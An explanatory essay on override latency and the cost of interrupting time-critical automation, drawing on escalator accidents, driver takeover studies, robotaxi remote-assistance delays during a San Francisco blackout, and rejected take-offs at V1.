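# The costs of human override in time-critical autonomous systems: delay, conflict and how to design for them

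## What a human override is and what it can cost

A human override is a command by which a person stops, blocks, changes or takes over what an automated system is doing. Examples include a pilot disconnecting the autopilot, a driver braking against the cruise control, and an exchange official halting trading. Using an override has drawbacks, even though engineers and lawmakers usually consider the power to override a safeguard. The command needs time to take effect, and it reaches a machine that is already carrying out an action.

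The stop button on an escalator is about the simplest override in daily use. Anyone may press it, it takes no training, and the danger it guards against is easy to see. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that even this button can fail in two ways. People may not press it when they should, or they may press it when nothing is wrong and injure riders with the sudden halt.

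Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, part of the Boston area's transit system. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, and none pressed the marked stop button. A passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

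On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. By then the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and this time someone stopped the machine within about two minutes, Perez reports. The woman's hand was injured, according to Elevator World (2026). The button was there both times, but one later case can't show that the campaign made the difference, since McCluskey's death had also been in the news.

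An unneeded stop does its damage much faster. In February 1994 Eugene Holzhauer was riding an escalator in a Maryland department store, one hand on the rail, when it stopped abruptly and he stumbled down ten to twelve steps, injuring his shoulder. Nobody established the cause. The escalator restarted with a key, ran normally and needed no repair. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.*, Judge Chasanow (1997) reasoned that someone pressing an emergency button, on purpose or by accident, was at least as likely an explanation as negligence by the store or its maintenance company. The engineer Lutfi Al-Sharif, in *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems*, puts the share of unplanned stops that lead to falls at 2.5%.

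Station operators have to weigh these risks against each other when deciding how visible to make the button. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its buttons because it feared pranks, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London lets anyone use the button but fines people who do so without reasonable cause. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach, which helps them reach one sooner if they need it.

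An autonomous system selects its own actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. An escalator is automated but hardly autonomous, because it runs at a set speed in a set direction. Autonomy comes in degrees, and Perez describes a scale that starts with tools that only propose an action for a person to approve. Systems further up the scale handle well-defined subtasks or hand control back when they meet something unexpected, and those at the top run continuously, subject only to a human override.

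A system is time-critical when the value of a command depends heavily on when it takes effect, so that a correct command may be useless or harmful a few seconds later. Automatic emergency braking in a car is both autonomous and time-critical. Software that reorders stock for a warehouse can be autonomous without being time-critical, because a manager who spots a bad order in the afternoon can usually cancel it the next morning.

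### Four kinds of override

The escalator button only allows a stop, which ends or pauses whatever the machine is doing. A veto blocks an action before it begins. In a redirection, the person changes the machine's goal, route or limits while it keeps running, as when a passenger gives a self-driving taxi a new destination. In a takeover, the person operates the controls directly and the automation is supposed to give way.

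Required approval and a veto both let a person block an action in advance, but they differ in what happens if the person doesn't respond. The action is blocked if the system needs approval, and goes ahead if the person only holds a veto. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) call these arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception" in military command systems. They favour consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when almost no time remains. Waiting for a slow human to consent can hold up a useful action, although under management by exception the same delay can let a bad one happen.

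Definitions of override vary slightly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that act in the physical world, gives its override interface five settings. Two require human approval, one for every action and the other only for high-risk actions. A third lets a person pause or stop the system at any time, and a fourth lets a person take over. The fifth allows only review afterwards, which can improve later runs but can't override the current one. No setting is specifically for redirection. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) uses "manual override" more narrowly, for a mechanism that gives the user direct control, and treats it as one part of a wider duty to build machines that defer to people.

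The kind of work a system does limits which overrides make sense. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) separates continuous real-time control, such as driving or flying, from case-by-case decisions, such as insurance claims or purchase orders. A claim can wait in a queue for someone to approve it. Keeping a car in its lane allows no such pause, because the machine makes small corrections all the time, and a person who had to approve each one would in effect be driving. Most overrides in continuous control therefore arrive while an action is under way. An override that arrives after the system has begun the action being overridden is a countermand.

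Overrides also differ from handovers in who starts them. In a handover, the machine prompts the person to take control, perhaps because a sensor has failed or it has reached the limit of the conditions it can handle. In an override, the person steps in on their own judgment, without a request from the system. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) treats this as the defining feature of a supervisor over a fully autonomous agent. A machine that requests a handover has already detected a problem, and it can be designed to slow down or stabilize itself before the person takes over. In an override, only the person may have noticed a problem, and the machine may still be pursuing its original goal at full speed when the command arrives.

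### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms are common in writing on human override. A human *in* the loop is someone the system needs in order to complete its action. A human *on* the loop watches the system run by itself and may intervene.

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a sensor measures something, a controller decides how to respond, an actuator carries out the response, and the sensor measures the result. *Humanwashing* (2026) points to an early drawing by Sheridan and colleagues that extends such a loop with a longer circuit running through a person. The essay also warns that "in the loop" has a second meaning, since a colleague who keeps you in the loop only gives you information. In practice, an operator can easily be in the loop in one sense but not the other, with a full set of displays but no way to act, or a working stop button but no idea what the machine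 is doing.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a sharper test, based on whether the decision can go ahead without the person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop. If it can, the person is on the loop, exercising control from outside. By this test, someone whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however carelessly they sign, and a bystander next to an escalator's stop button is on the loop.

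A person's role can differ between functions of the same machine. In the paper's example, a car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct as it occurs. The driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which the paper counts as control on the loop exercised in advance. That is a loose use of the term, since an earlier setting doesn't help a driver whose car is braking for no reason.

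Other writers use the same terms differently, sometimes in contradictory ways. Cowen and Williams define a person in the loop as having complete control to start or stop the automation, and a person on the loop as controlling only its planning. Someone whose whole job is to press stop would therefore be in the loop by their definition but on the loop by the more common one. The labels are useful shorthand for whether the machine waits for a person, but readers can infer very little from them about whether that person could intervene in time, or what would happen if they did.

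### The cost of delay and the cost of conflict

A human override can have two kinds of cost. The cost of delay is the harm done before the command takes effect, and the cost of conflict is the harm the command causes by interfering with an action already under way.

Delay grows with override latency, the time from the moment a situation calls for an override to the moment the override takes effect. Al-Sharif finds that a busy public escalator takes about two seconds to come to rest after someone presses stop. The electrical system takes around 350 milliseconds to respond and the mechanical parts another 360. The brake then takes about 890 milliseconds to build up its force, and the steps travel for a final 400 under full braking. At Davis station, those two seconds would have added little to more than twenty minutes of human inaction. Conflict would have caused almost no harm there, because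 the other riders were walking past on the parallel staircase and a sudden stop would have thrown nobody. If someone did press the button without cause on the day Holzhauer fell, there was no emergency for a delay to make worse, and all the harm came from the stop.

Escalators also show that an override with less delay can cause more conflict. *Intelligent Braking Systems for Public Service Escalators* (Al-Sharif, 2004) describes a test in which riders rated different kinds of stop from 1 (very bad) to 10 (very good). The conventional brake scored 2. A stop with the brakes lifted, in which friction alone slowed the machine, scored 10. The peak deceleration measured in that friction stop was 0.24 metres per second squared, which implies that an escalator running at 0.75 metres per second would take at least three seconds to stop. The conventional brake was quicker but caused high conflict,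 while the friction stop caused none that riders could tell. The ratings measure comfort rather than falls, and the friction stop was made on an unloaded machine, but the scores closely followed peak deceleration.

Stopping more slowly also has a drawback. In the same tests, a gentler setting of an experimental brake raised the rating from 5 to 8, but it also raised the target stopping time from 1.5 to 2.4 seconds and the target stopping distance from 0.6 to 0.9 metres. The gentler setting is plainly better for a rider holding the handrail, but it means another 30 centimetres of travel for someone whose sleeve is caught in the machinery. Al-Sharif calls this the dilemma facing the designer of the brakes, and the European escalator standard addresses it by setting both a maximum and a minimum stopping distance. An escalator running at half a metre per second must stop within one metre when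 full, which limits the delay, and must take at least 20 centimetres to stop when empty, which softens the jolt.

Better engineering can ease the trade-off. An ordinary brake applies the same force whatever the load, so one strong enough for a crowd stops an almost empty escalator with a jerk. The experimental brake measured the speed throughout the stop and adjusted its pressure to match. It stopped the escalator in around 0.85 metres when empty and 1.1 metres when full, and kept the deceleration below the limit of 1 metre per second squared that Al-Sharif had set for the tests.

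An override is worth giving when the harm it can still prevent is greater than the harm the collision will do, and both may change from second to second. The time window runs from the moment the situation calls for an override to the last moment at which one would help. For McCluskey, it had evidently closed by 5:21. A commit point is the moment after which an action cannot be taken back, or after which stopping does more harm than continuing. An escalator ride scarcely has one, but a car at a railway crossing reaches one once it is on the tracks, where the driver should keep going.

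A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. Al-Sharif describes a dangerous one in escalators. When someone presses stop on a crowded escalator going down, the motor disconnects, and if the brake is too weak to hold the load, gravity speeds the steps up. Passengers press the button repeatedly, but this has no effect because the motor is already off. In a 1988 incident at the CN Tower in Toronto that sent nine children to hospital, witnesses said an escalator seemed to accelerate after an adult, worried about crowding at the bottom, pressed the stop button.

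Authority is the right to have one's command carried out when commands conflict. A person can have authority to stop a system but not to restart it. In the store where Holzhauer fell, any customer could stop the escalator, but restarting it took a key. A safe state is a condition in which the system can be left without further harm, which depends on where it is and what it is doing. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez objects that it leaves open what counts as one. A system that has stopped is not always in a safe state. After a runaway, staff sometimes leave the escalator where it came to rest, and new passengers mistake it for an ordinary staircase and climb on until there are enough of them to set it moving again.

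## How long a human override takes

Override latency is the sum of several smaller delays. A person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and then act, perhaps by pressing a pedal. The command has to reach the machine, and the machine has to respond. An override helps only if all of this fits into the time window:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + transmission + machine response ≤ time window

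The stages can overlap. A driver may move a foot towards the brake while still working out what is ahead, so each term should count only the time its stage adds to the total. Each stage's share of the delay varies widely from case to case. At Davis station, the human stages accounted for nearly all of the delay. Transmission takes almost no time for a driver at the wheel, but a remote operator's command has to cross a network, and an operator may not be free to look at the problem immediately.

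Speeding up a short stage barely shortens an override when another stage takes much longer. Halving a brake response of 0.2 seconds saves 0.1 seconds, which hardly matters if the driver needs 2.5 seconds to reach the pedal.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stationary obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead. The car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 900 ÷ 14, which is about 64 metres. That leaves 36 metres, which the car covers in 1.2 seconds. Braking must start within this time window to avoid a crash.

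A car travelling at 30 metres per second is 100 metres from an obstacle and can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. If an automatic brake starts working after 0.2 seconds, the car stops after about 70 metres. If a human takes over and the brakes start working after 2.7 seconds, the car has already covered 81 metres without slowing and has 19 left. Even under maximum braking, it hits the obstacle at √(900 − 2 × 7 × 19), or about 25 metres per second (91 km/h).

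| Delay before the brakes work | Distance covered by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stops 30 m short |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | Stops 6 m short |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | Hits at 11 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | Hits at 18 m/s |
| 2.7 s | 81 m | Hits at 25 m/s |

The harm rises steeply just after the window closes. Braking half a second later turns a stop with 6 metres to spare into a crash at about 40 km/h. Braking that starts after 1.2 seconds still lowers the impact speed, until the car would reach the obstacle at 3.3 seconds. The length of the window therefore depends on whether "help" means preventing the crash or making it less severe.

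Seeing the obstacle earlier would help this driver more than reacting faster. If the obstacle is seen at 200 metres, the time available to start braking increases to about 4.5 seconds, and the driver who needs 2.7 seconds stops 55 metres short of it.

### How quickly drivers take over

The 2.7 seconds in the example is an average from driving experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study an automated system was driving, and the participant's hands were off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The studies measured the time from the car's request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They yielded 520 average times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72.

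Much of that range reflects how urgently drivers had to respond. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average, while participants in another experiment who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a long takeover time is weak evidence that the driver couldn't have been faster. The mean for highly urgent situations, 2.25 seconds, is probably the fairer figure for an emergency. In the braking example, a driver who took that long would still crash at 21 metres per second.

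Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to drivers' mean takeover time, more than the whole time window in the example. Looking at a screen fixed to the car added only 0.29 seconds compared with doing no other task, and tasks that involved only listening or thinking had no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which drivers needed longer to move their arms back to the driving position than to perceive and process the warning. If that holds generally, most of the delay from a handheld device occurs in the acting stage. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert ones, though few experiments tested this.

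Drivers also take longer to take over in dense traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reproduces figures from an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers without a second task averaged 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation on the quiet road added less than 0.2 seconds. A driver in dense traffic has more to understand before choosing a response and may not be able to swerve into the next lane.

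Most of these experiments probably underestimate how long drivers would take to override a machine on the road. Participants were about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A driver on the road may never have had to take over before. Studies also left out participants who didn't respond, which lowers the average. But nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less need to rush.

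Figures from real cars are lower. Liang and colleagues draw on an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the average across the data was 1.14 seconds, which would only just fit the 1.2-second window in the braking example. Test drivers are presumably watching the road and expecting trouble, so ordinary owners may take longer.

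An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Takeover times are right-skewed, so most drivers cluster at the fast end and a minority take much longer. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, also included in the 2025 review, older drivers who had been reading averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would need about 8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82 across conditions, so conditions that slow the average driver tend to slow the slowest drivers even more. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't establish how much time is safe, since a crash may depend on an extreme case such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

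Most of these experiments also differ from overrides because they tested handovers, in which a warning prompted the driver to take over. Warnings shortened the response by 0.58 seconds, but even drivers without one faced a plainly visible event, such as an obstacle in their lane. A driver whose car is slowly drifting towards the wrong exit may take far longer to notice, and averages from sudden emergencies give little indication of how long.

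*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on recordings of 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers using systems that control speed and steering while the driver supervises. It excludes takeovers explained by a planned turn, lane change or stop, and examines 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another car. Because these takeovers had no request to mark when they should have begun, the researchers measured everything from the moment the assistance switched off.

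In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the assistance switched off, so driver and system were briefly active at the same time. The danger often kept growing after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured this with time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if both cars keep their current speeds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after that point than in the five seconds before it. Among cases with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

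Some of that decline is unsurprising. Drivers often take over because the gap is closing, and it would have kept closing for a moment whoever was in control, so the data don't show that taking over made matters worse. But they do show that measurement should continue past the end of automated control, because the driver's braking needs another second or so to build up and reverse the decline. Most laboratory studies stop measuring even earlier, at the first press of the pedal or turn of the wheel. How well drivers then handle the car is a separate question, and a quick grab at the wheel can be dangerous.

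### The ten-second rule

International vehicle rules give drivers far more time than the experimental averages. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It entered into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it.

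When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a warning called a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may not begin this "minimum risk manoeuvre" until ten seconds after the first warning. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

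Ten seconds is nearly four times the mean in the meta-analysis, and enough for the driver who takes 8 seconds. It is also near the middle of the 5 to 15 seconds that individual experiments have recommended, according to the review by Liang and colleagues. Researchers have often used 7 seconds, but one of the first teams to test it found that drivers still understood the situation poorly. Some people take longer than ten seconds. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment in which takeovers lasted between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, but those drivers had no reason to hurry, which the regulation's escalating alarm would give them.

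The review cites research warning that drivers who see nothing wrong may treat a much earlier request as a false alarm. The regulation instead tries to keep the driver available to take over. The system must check for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and it counts the driver as unavailable unless at least two kinds of sign have appeared in the past 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the system gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. Any film playing on the car's own display must stop as soon as the demand begins.

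For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to issue a demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At a constant 30 metres per second, a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds. It should then slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so it needs at least another 112 metres to stop. It would therefore have to issue the demand more than 400 metres ahead.

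Under the regulation, the system must brake or swerve by itself once avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. With an obstacle 100 metres away, the car in the earlier example would reach that threshold after a third of a second, so the driver would not get ten seconds to respond. The ten seconds also apply only when the system detects that it needs help. If a driver spots a hazard the system has missed, the time available depends on the car's speed and its distance from the hazard.

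### Delay on the network

Self-driving taxis have nobody at the wheel, so their operators rely on remote staff when a car is unsure how to proceed. These staff usually answer a question or suggest a route, rather than steering or braking, and the car keeps driving itself. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, says its staff respond to specific requests from the car, which can use or reject their advice. The noticing stage therefore depends largely on the car, which won't request help if it misjudges a situation with high confidence.

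In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long messages take to travel between their vehicles and their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, gives average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported one of the fastest connections, at 100 to 140 milliseconds, but a worst case of 500. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures.

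Waymo reports that its messages take a median of 150 milliseconds to reach its American staff and 250 to reach those overseas. Markey's report treats these medians as averages. Half of the messages take longer, and the medians don't show how much longer, which matters most in an emergency.

One-way figures also understate the delay, because the image takes time to reach the operator and the response takes time to travel back. Motional's connection takes 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 milliseconds back, a total of 380 milliseconds before counting the operator's thinking time. If both directions took as long as May Mobility's worst case, the round trip would take a full second. A car moving at 13 metres per second, a little under 30 miles per hour, would travel 13 metres in that time.

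Markey's office cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, which found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Several of the reported connections would reach that figure on a round trip. The figure can't simply be applied to remote *assistance*, for which the office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay. A remote driver constantly makes small steering corrections, each in response to the effect of the last, and a delayed picture makes all of them less accurate, whereas someone who confirms that a road is closed gives a single answer that will usually still be true half a second later.

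The figure applies more directly to Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed the car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which might be tolerable in an empty car park but less so beside a pedestrian. Without Tesla's delay figures, nobody outside the company can judge how close its delay is to 300 milliseconds.

The companies replied that their cars would ignore outdated or unsafe advice, and many of their vehicles pull over or otherwise stop if the connection becomes too slow. But the report cites an incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. Investigators found that the operator's answer was wrong, but nothing so far shows that it was late. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for network delay and rules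 on where remote staff may work and what qualifications they need.

Even the worst of these network delays is shorter than the average time a driver takes to respond in experiments. A remote operator who is busy with another car can cause a far longer delay.

### When requests pile up

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that these requests spiked. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

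These requests were a form of required approval. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars and each check presumably seemed a small burden. During the blackout, the cars waited for approval to do something they could generally do by themselves.

People trying to intervene from outside also had to wait. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers on the hotline, according to a summary of a city hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. When a fire crew needs a stalled car moved, time on hold adds to the override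 latency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie got through by calling the company's chief executive and asking for the cars to come off the road.

The harm is hard to measure. San Francisco told the state regulator of three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, but cautioned that its records couldn't give a full picture. A Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Some cars had stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, where a stationary vehicle is a hazard.

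Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause escalating delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would explain. He called this speculation, and Waymo has since confirmed the backlog but not that cause. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then be a bad policy, because an answer doesn't help the cars behind until the car at the front moves.

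A queue for remote help can grow quickly. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. None of the seven companies Senator Markey asked would say how often its cars request help, so the remaining numbers here are invented. If each request occupies an agent for 20 seconds, 70 agents can clear 3.5 requests a second. On an ordinary day, with each car asking once an hour, about 17 agents would be busy at any moment and a car would hardly ever wait.

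Suppose that requests arrive at 4.5 a second for ten minutes. A thousand cars in one dark city could produce that rate if each sent a request about once every four minutes. The queue grows by one request a second and reaches 600 by the end. Agents take 3.5 requests a second, so the last car to join the queue waits nearly three minutes. That wait is hundreds of times longer than the network delay, even though demand exceeds capacity by less than a third.

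The backlog remains after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 3 a second, which the agents could normally handle easily, the queue shrinks by only one request every two seconds and takes 20 minutes to clear. Unfamiliar situations may also take longer to judge. If each request takes 30 seconds instead of 20, the same ten-minute surge leaves a backlog of 1,300, and the last car waits more than nine minutes. Real waits could be even longer, because waiting cars block others, which may then ask for help too.

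One agent for every 43 cars is more than enough if the cars need help at different times. A flat tyre on one car doesn't make a flat tyre on another more likely, so a large fleet produces such requests at a fairly steady rate. But in a blackout, every car in the area faces the same problem at once. Demand for human attention peaks during events like this, when police, dispatchers and city officials are also most likely to need the operator. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few people to handle them.

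Hiring enough agents for the peak would leave most of them idle nearly all the time. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It announced an update that gives the whole fleet information about regional power outages, so that cars can more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights are out, and it promised to revise its emergency procedures. During the blackout, it had paused the service, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

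The update addresses a request that Waymo now knows its cars will send, but it helps less with problems nobody has foreseen. On July 4, 2026, Waymo vehicles again contributed to gridlock, this time during San Francisco's holiday celebrations, and the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). It is unclear whether a backlog of requests contributed to the gridlock that day.

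## The point after which stopping is worse than continuing

A late override may be useless or make matters worse, depending on the kind of commit point the action has passed. Some actions can no longer be stopped or undone, as when a missile with no abort link leaves its launcher or a program sends an email. People can then only compensate, which means taking a new action to offset the effects of the first. Other actions can still be stopped, but stopping would now do more harm than finishing, as with the car on the railway crossing.

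An inequality describes this second kind of commit point. Let S(t) be the expected harm if a stop begins at time t, and C(t) the expected harm if the action continues. To get an expected harm, multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Stopping is the better choice as long as

S(t) < C(t)

and the commit point is the moment after which S(t) stays above C(t). Both sides change with time. On a runway, S is close to zero at walking pace and climbs as the aircraft gains speed and uses up tarmac. C depends on what has gone wrong. A minor warning light adds almost nothing to it, while a jammed control can make it enormous. Different faults therefore have different commit points, and an aircraft that can't fly may have none at all.

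Rejected take-offs are the best-documented case, with records of the results going back to 1959. Pilots normally fly take-offs by hand, so a crew that rejects one is stopping its own action rather than overriding a machine. But the crew still has only a few seconds to judge whether stopping is worse than continuing.

### What sets V1

Before each take-off, the crew obtains a speed called V1. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines it as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as braking or reducing thrust, and still halt the aircraft within the planned distance. The regulations also define it as the lowest speed from which an aircraft that has just lost its most critical engine can continue and still reach the required height, normally 35 feet, by the end of the take-off distance.

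A stop uses up runway while the aircraft speeds up, while the crew switches from accelerating to stopping, and while the brakes work. If the aircraft accelerates at *a*, the switch takes *d* seconds at constant speed and the brakes slow it at *b*, a stop begun at speed *v* needs this much runway:

v²/2a + dv + v²/2b

Suppose the runway is 2,500 metres long, the aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3, and switching from accelerating to braking takes 2 seconds. The aircraft can stop on the runway from speed v if v²/4 + 2v + v²/6 is no more than 2,500, which gives a commit speed of about 75 metres per second (146 knots). When it reaches that speed, the aircraft has used 1,406 metres. It covers another 150 during the switch and needs 938 to brake.

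| Stop begins at | Time after reaching 75 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m/s | 0 s | Stops 6 m before the end |
| 76 m/s | 0.5 s | Leaves the runway at 19 m/s |
| 77 m/s | 1.0 s | Leaves at 27 m/s |
| 78 m/s | 1.5 s | Leaves at 34 m/s |
| 80 m/s | 2.5 s | Leaves at 44 m/s |

A crew that starts braking two and a half seconds late runs off the end of the runway at almost 160 km/h. Another 500 metres of runway raises the commit speed to about 82 metres per second. A wet surface that cuts braking to 2 metres per second squared lowers it to 69, and doubling the delay from 2 to 4 seconds lowers it to 73.

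The delay in the example resembles an allowance in American certification rules. Under *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), issued by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, manufacturers must add the distance an aircraft covers in two seconds at V1 to the stopping distance that test pilots achieve. The allowance gives an ordinary crew time to apply the brakes, close the throttles and raise the speedbrake panels on the wings, but no time to decide whether to stop. The FAA warns in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* that "decision speed" is a misleading name for V1, because a crew that starts deciding at V1 will start stopping too late.

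The rules allow at least one second before V1 for recognizing a failure, so in the example the crew could stop in time only if the engine failed at or below 73 metres per second. Some crews need longer. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) describes a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed without warning just before V1. In 14% of cases at least two seconds passed before anyone called out the failure, and in 35% at least two seconds passed between the call and the pilot's reaction. A crew that needed four seconds in all could stop in time only if the engine failed at or below 67 metres per second.

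An airline can't choose a very low V1, because the aircraft must also be able to continue the takeoff if an engine fails at that speed. The earlier an engine fails, the more speed the aircraft has to gain on reduced power, and the more runway it needs to get airborne. An overloaded aircraft would pass through a range of speeds at which it could neither stop nor take off safely after an engine failure, so the rules cap its weight. At the heaviest weight a runway permits, the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop is typically also the lowest from which it can continue the takeoff. A lighter aircraft could do either over a range of speeds.

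Extra caution therefore costs airlines money. From 1978 the FAA required new designs to allow for two seconds of continued acceleration past V1, which would lower the commit speed in the example to about 73.5 metres per second. Airlines flying those designs sometimes had to carry fewer passengers or less cargo than competitors flying older ones. In 1998 the FAA replaced the requirement with the milder two-second allowance, and in exchange made manufacturers account for wet runways and worn brakes.

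### What the accident record shows

The FAA estimates that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000. More than three quarters of these stops begin at 80 knots or less and almost never cause an accident. About 2% begin above 120 knots. Between 1959 and 2003, rejected take-offs by western-built jets led to 97 overruns classed as accidents or serious incidents, which killed more than 400 people. If nearly all of these overruns followed stops begun above 120 knots, roughly one in thirty of those high-speed stops ended in such an overrun.

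In 55% of the 97 rejected take-offs, the crew began to stop after V1. In about 52%, not necessarily the same flights, the aircraft could have continued the take-off and landed safely. Engine trouble prompted only about a fifth of the stops. One crew rejected a take-off four knots above V1 because the copilot's side window had opened. The aircraft hit a blast fence, which tore open the left wing, and caught fire. At LaGuardia in 1989, a crew struggling to steer began to stop five knots above V1 on a wet runway, and the aircraft broke apart against piers in the river. Two of the 57 passengers died (Pope, 1991, *When A Rejected Takeoff Goes Bad*).

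These figures don't give the probability that a late stop will fail, because the sample contains only overruns. A crew that stops after V1 with runway to spare may never appear in it. Airlines rarely publicize flights that continue with a burst tyre and land normally. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can be sure what would have happened if each crew had continued, but its analysts found virtually no commercial flight in which the crew chose to continue the takeoff and the aircraft was unable to do so.

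The FAA guide belongs to the Takeoff Safety Training Aid, a training package that the industry released in 1993 to reduce such accidents. Van Es looked for its effect in 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008, including some with propeller-driven airliners. In all of them the stop began after V1, and in 90% the aircraft failed to stop on the runway. The rate of these events per take-off fell by about a quarter after 1993. Boeing counted 22 overruns in the 1990s, down from 28 in the 1980s, despite nearly 50% more take-offs, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Says Industry/FAA Efforts To Reduce Overrun Accidents Paying Off*.

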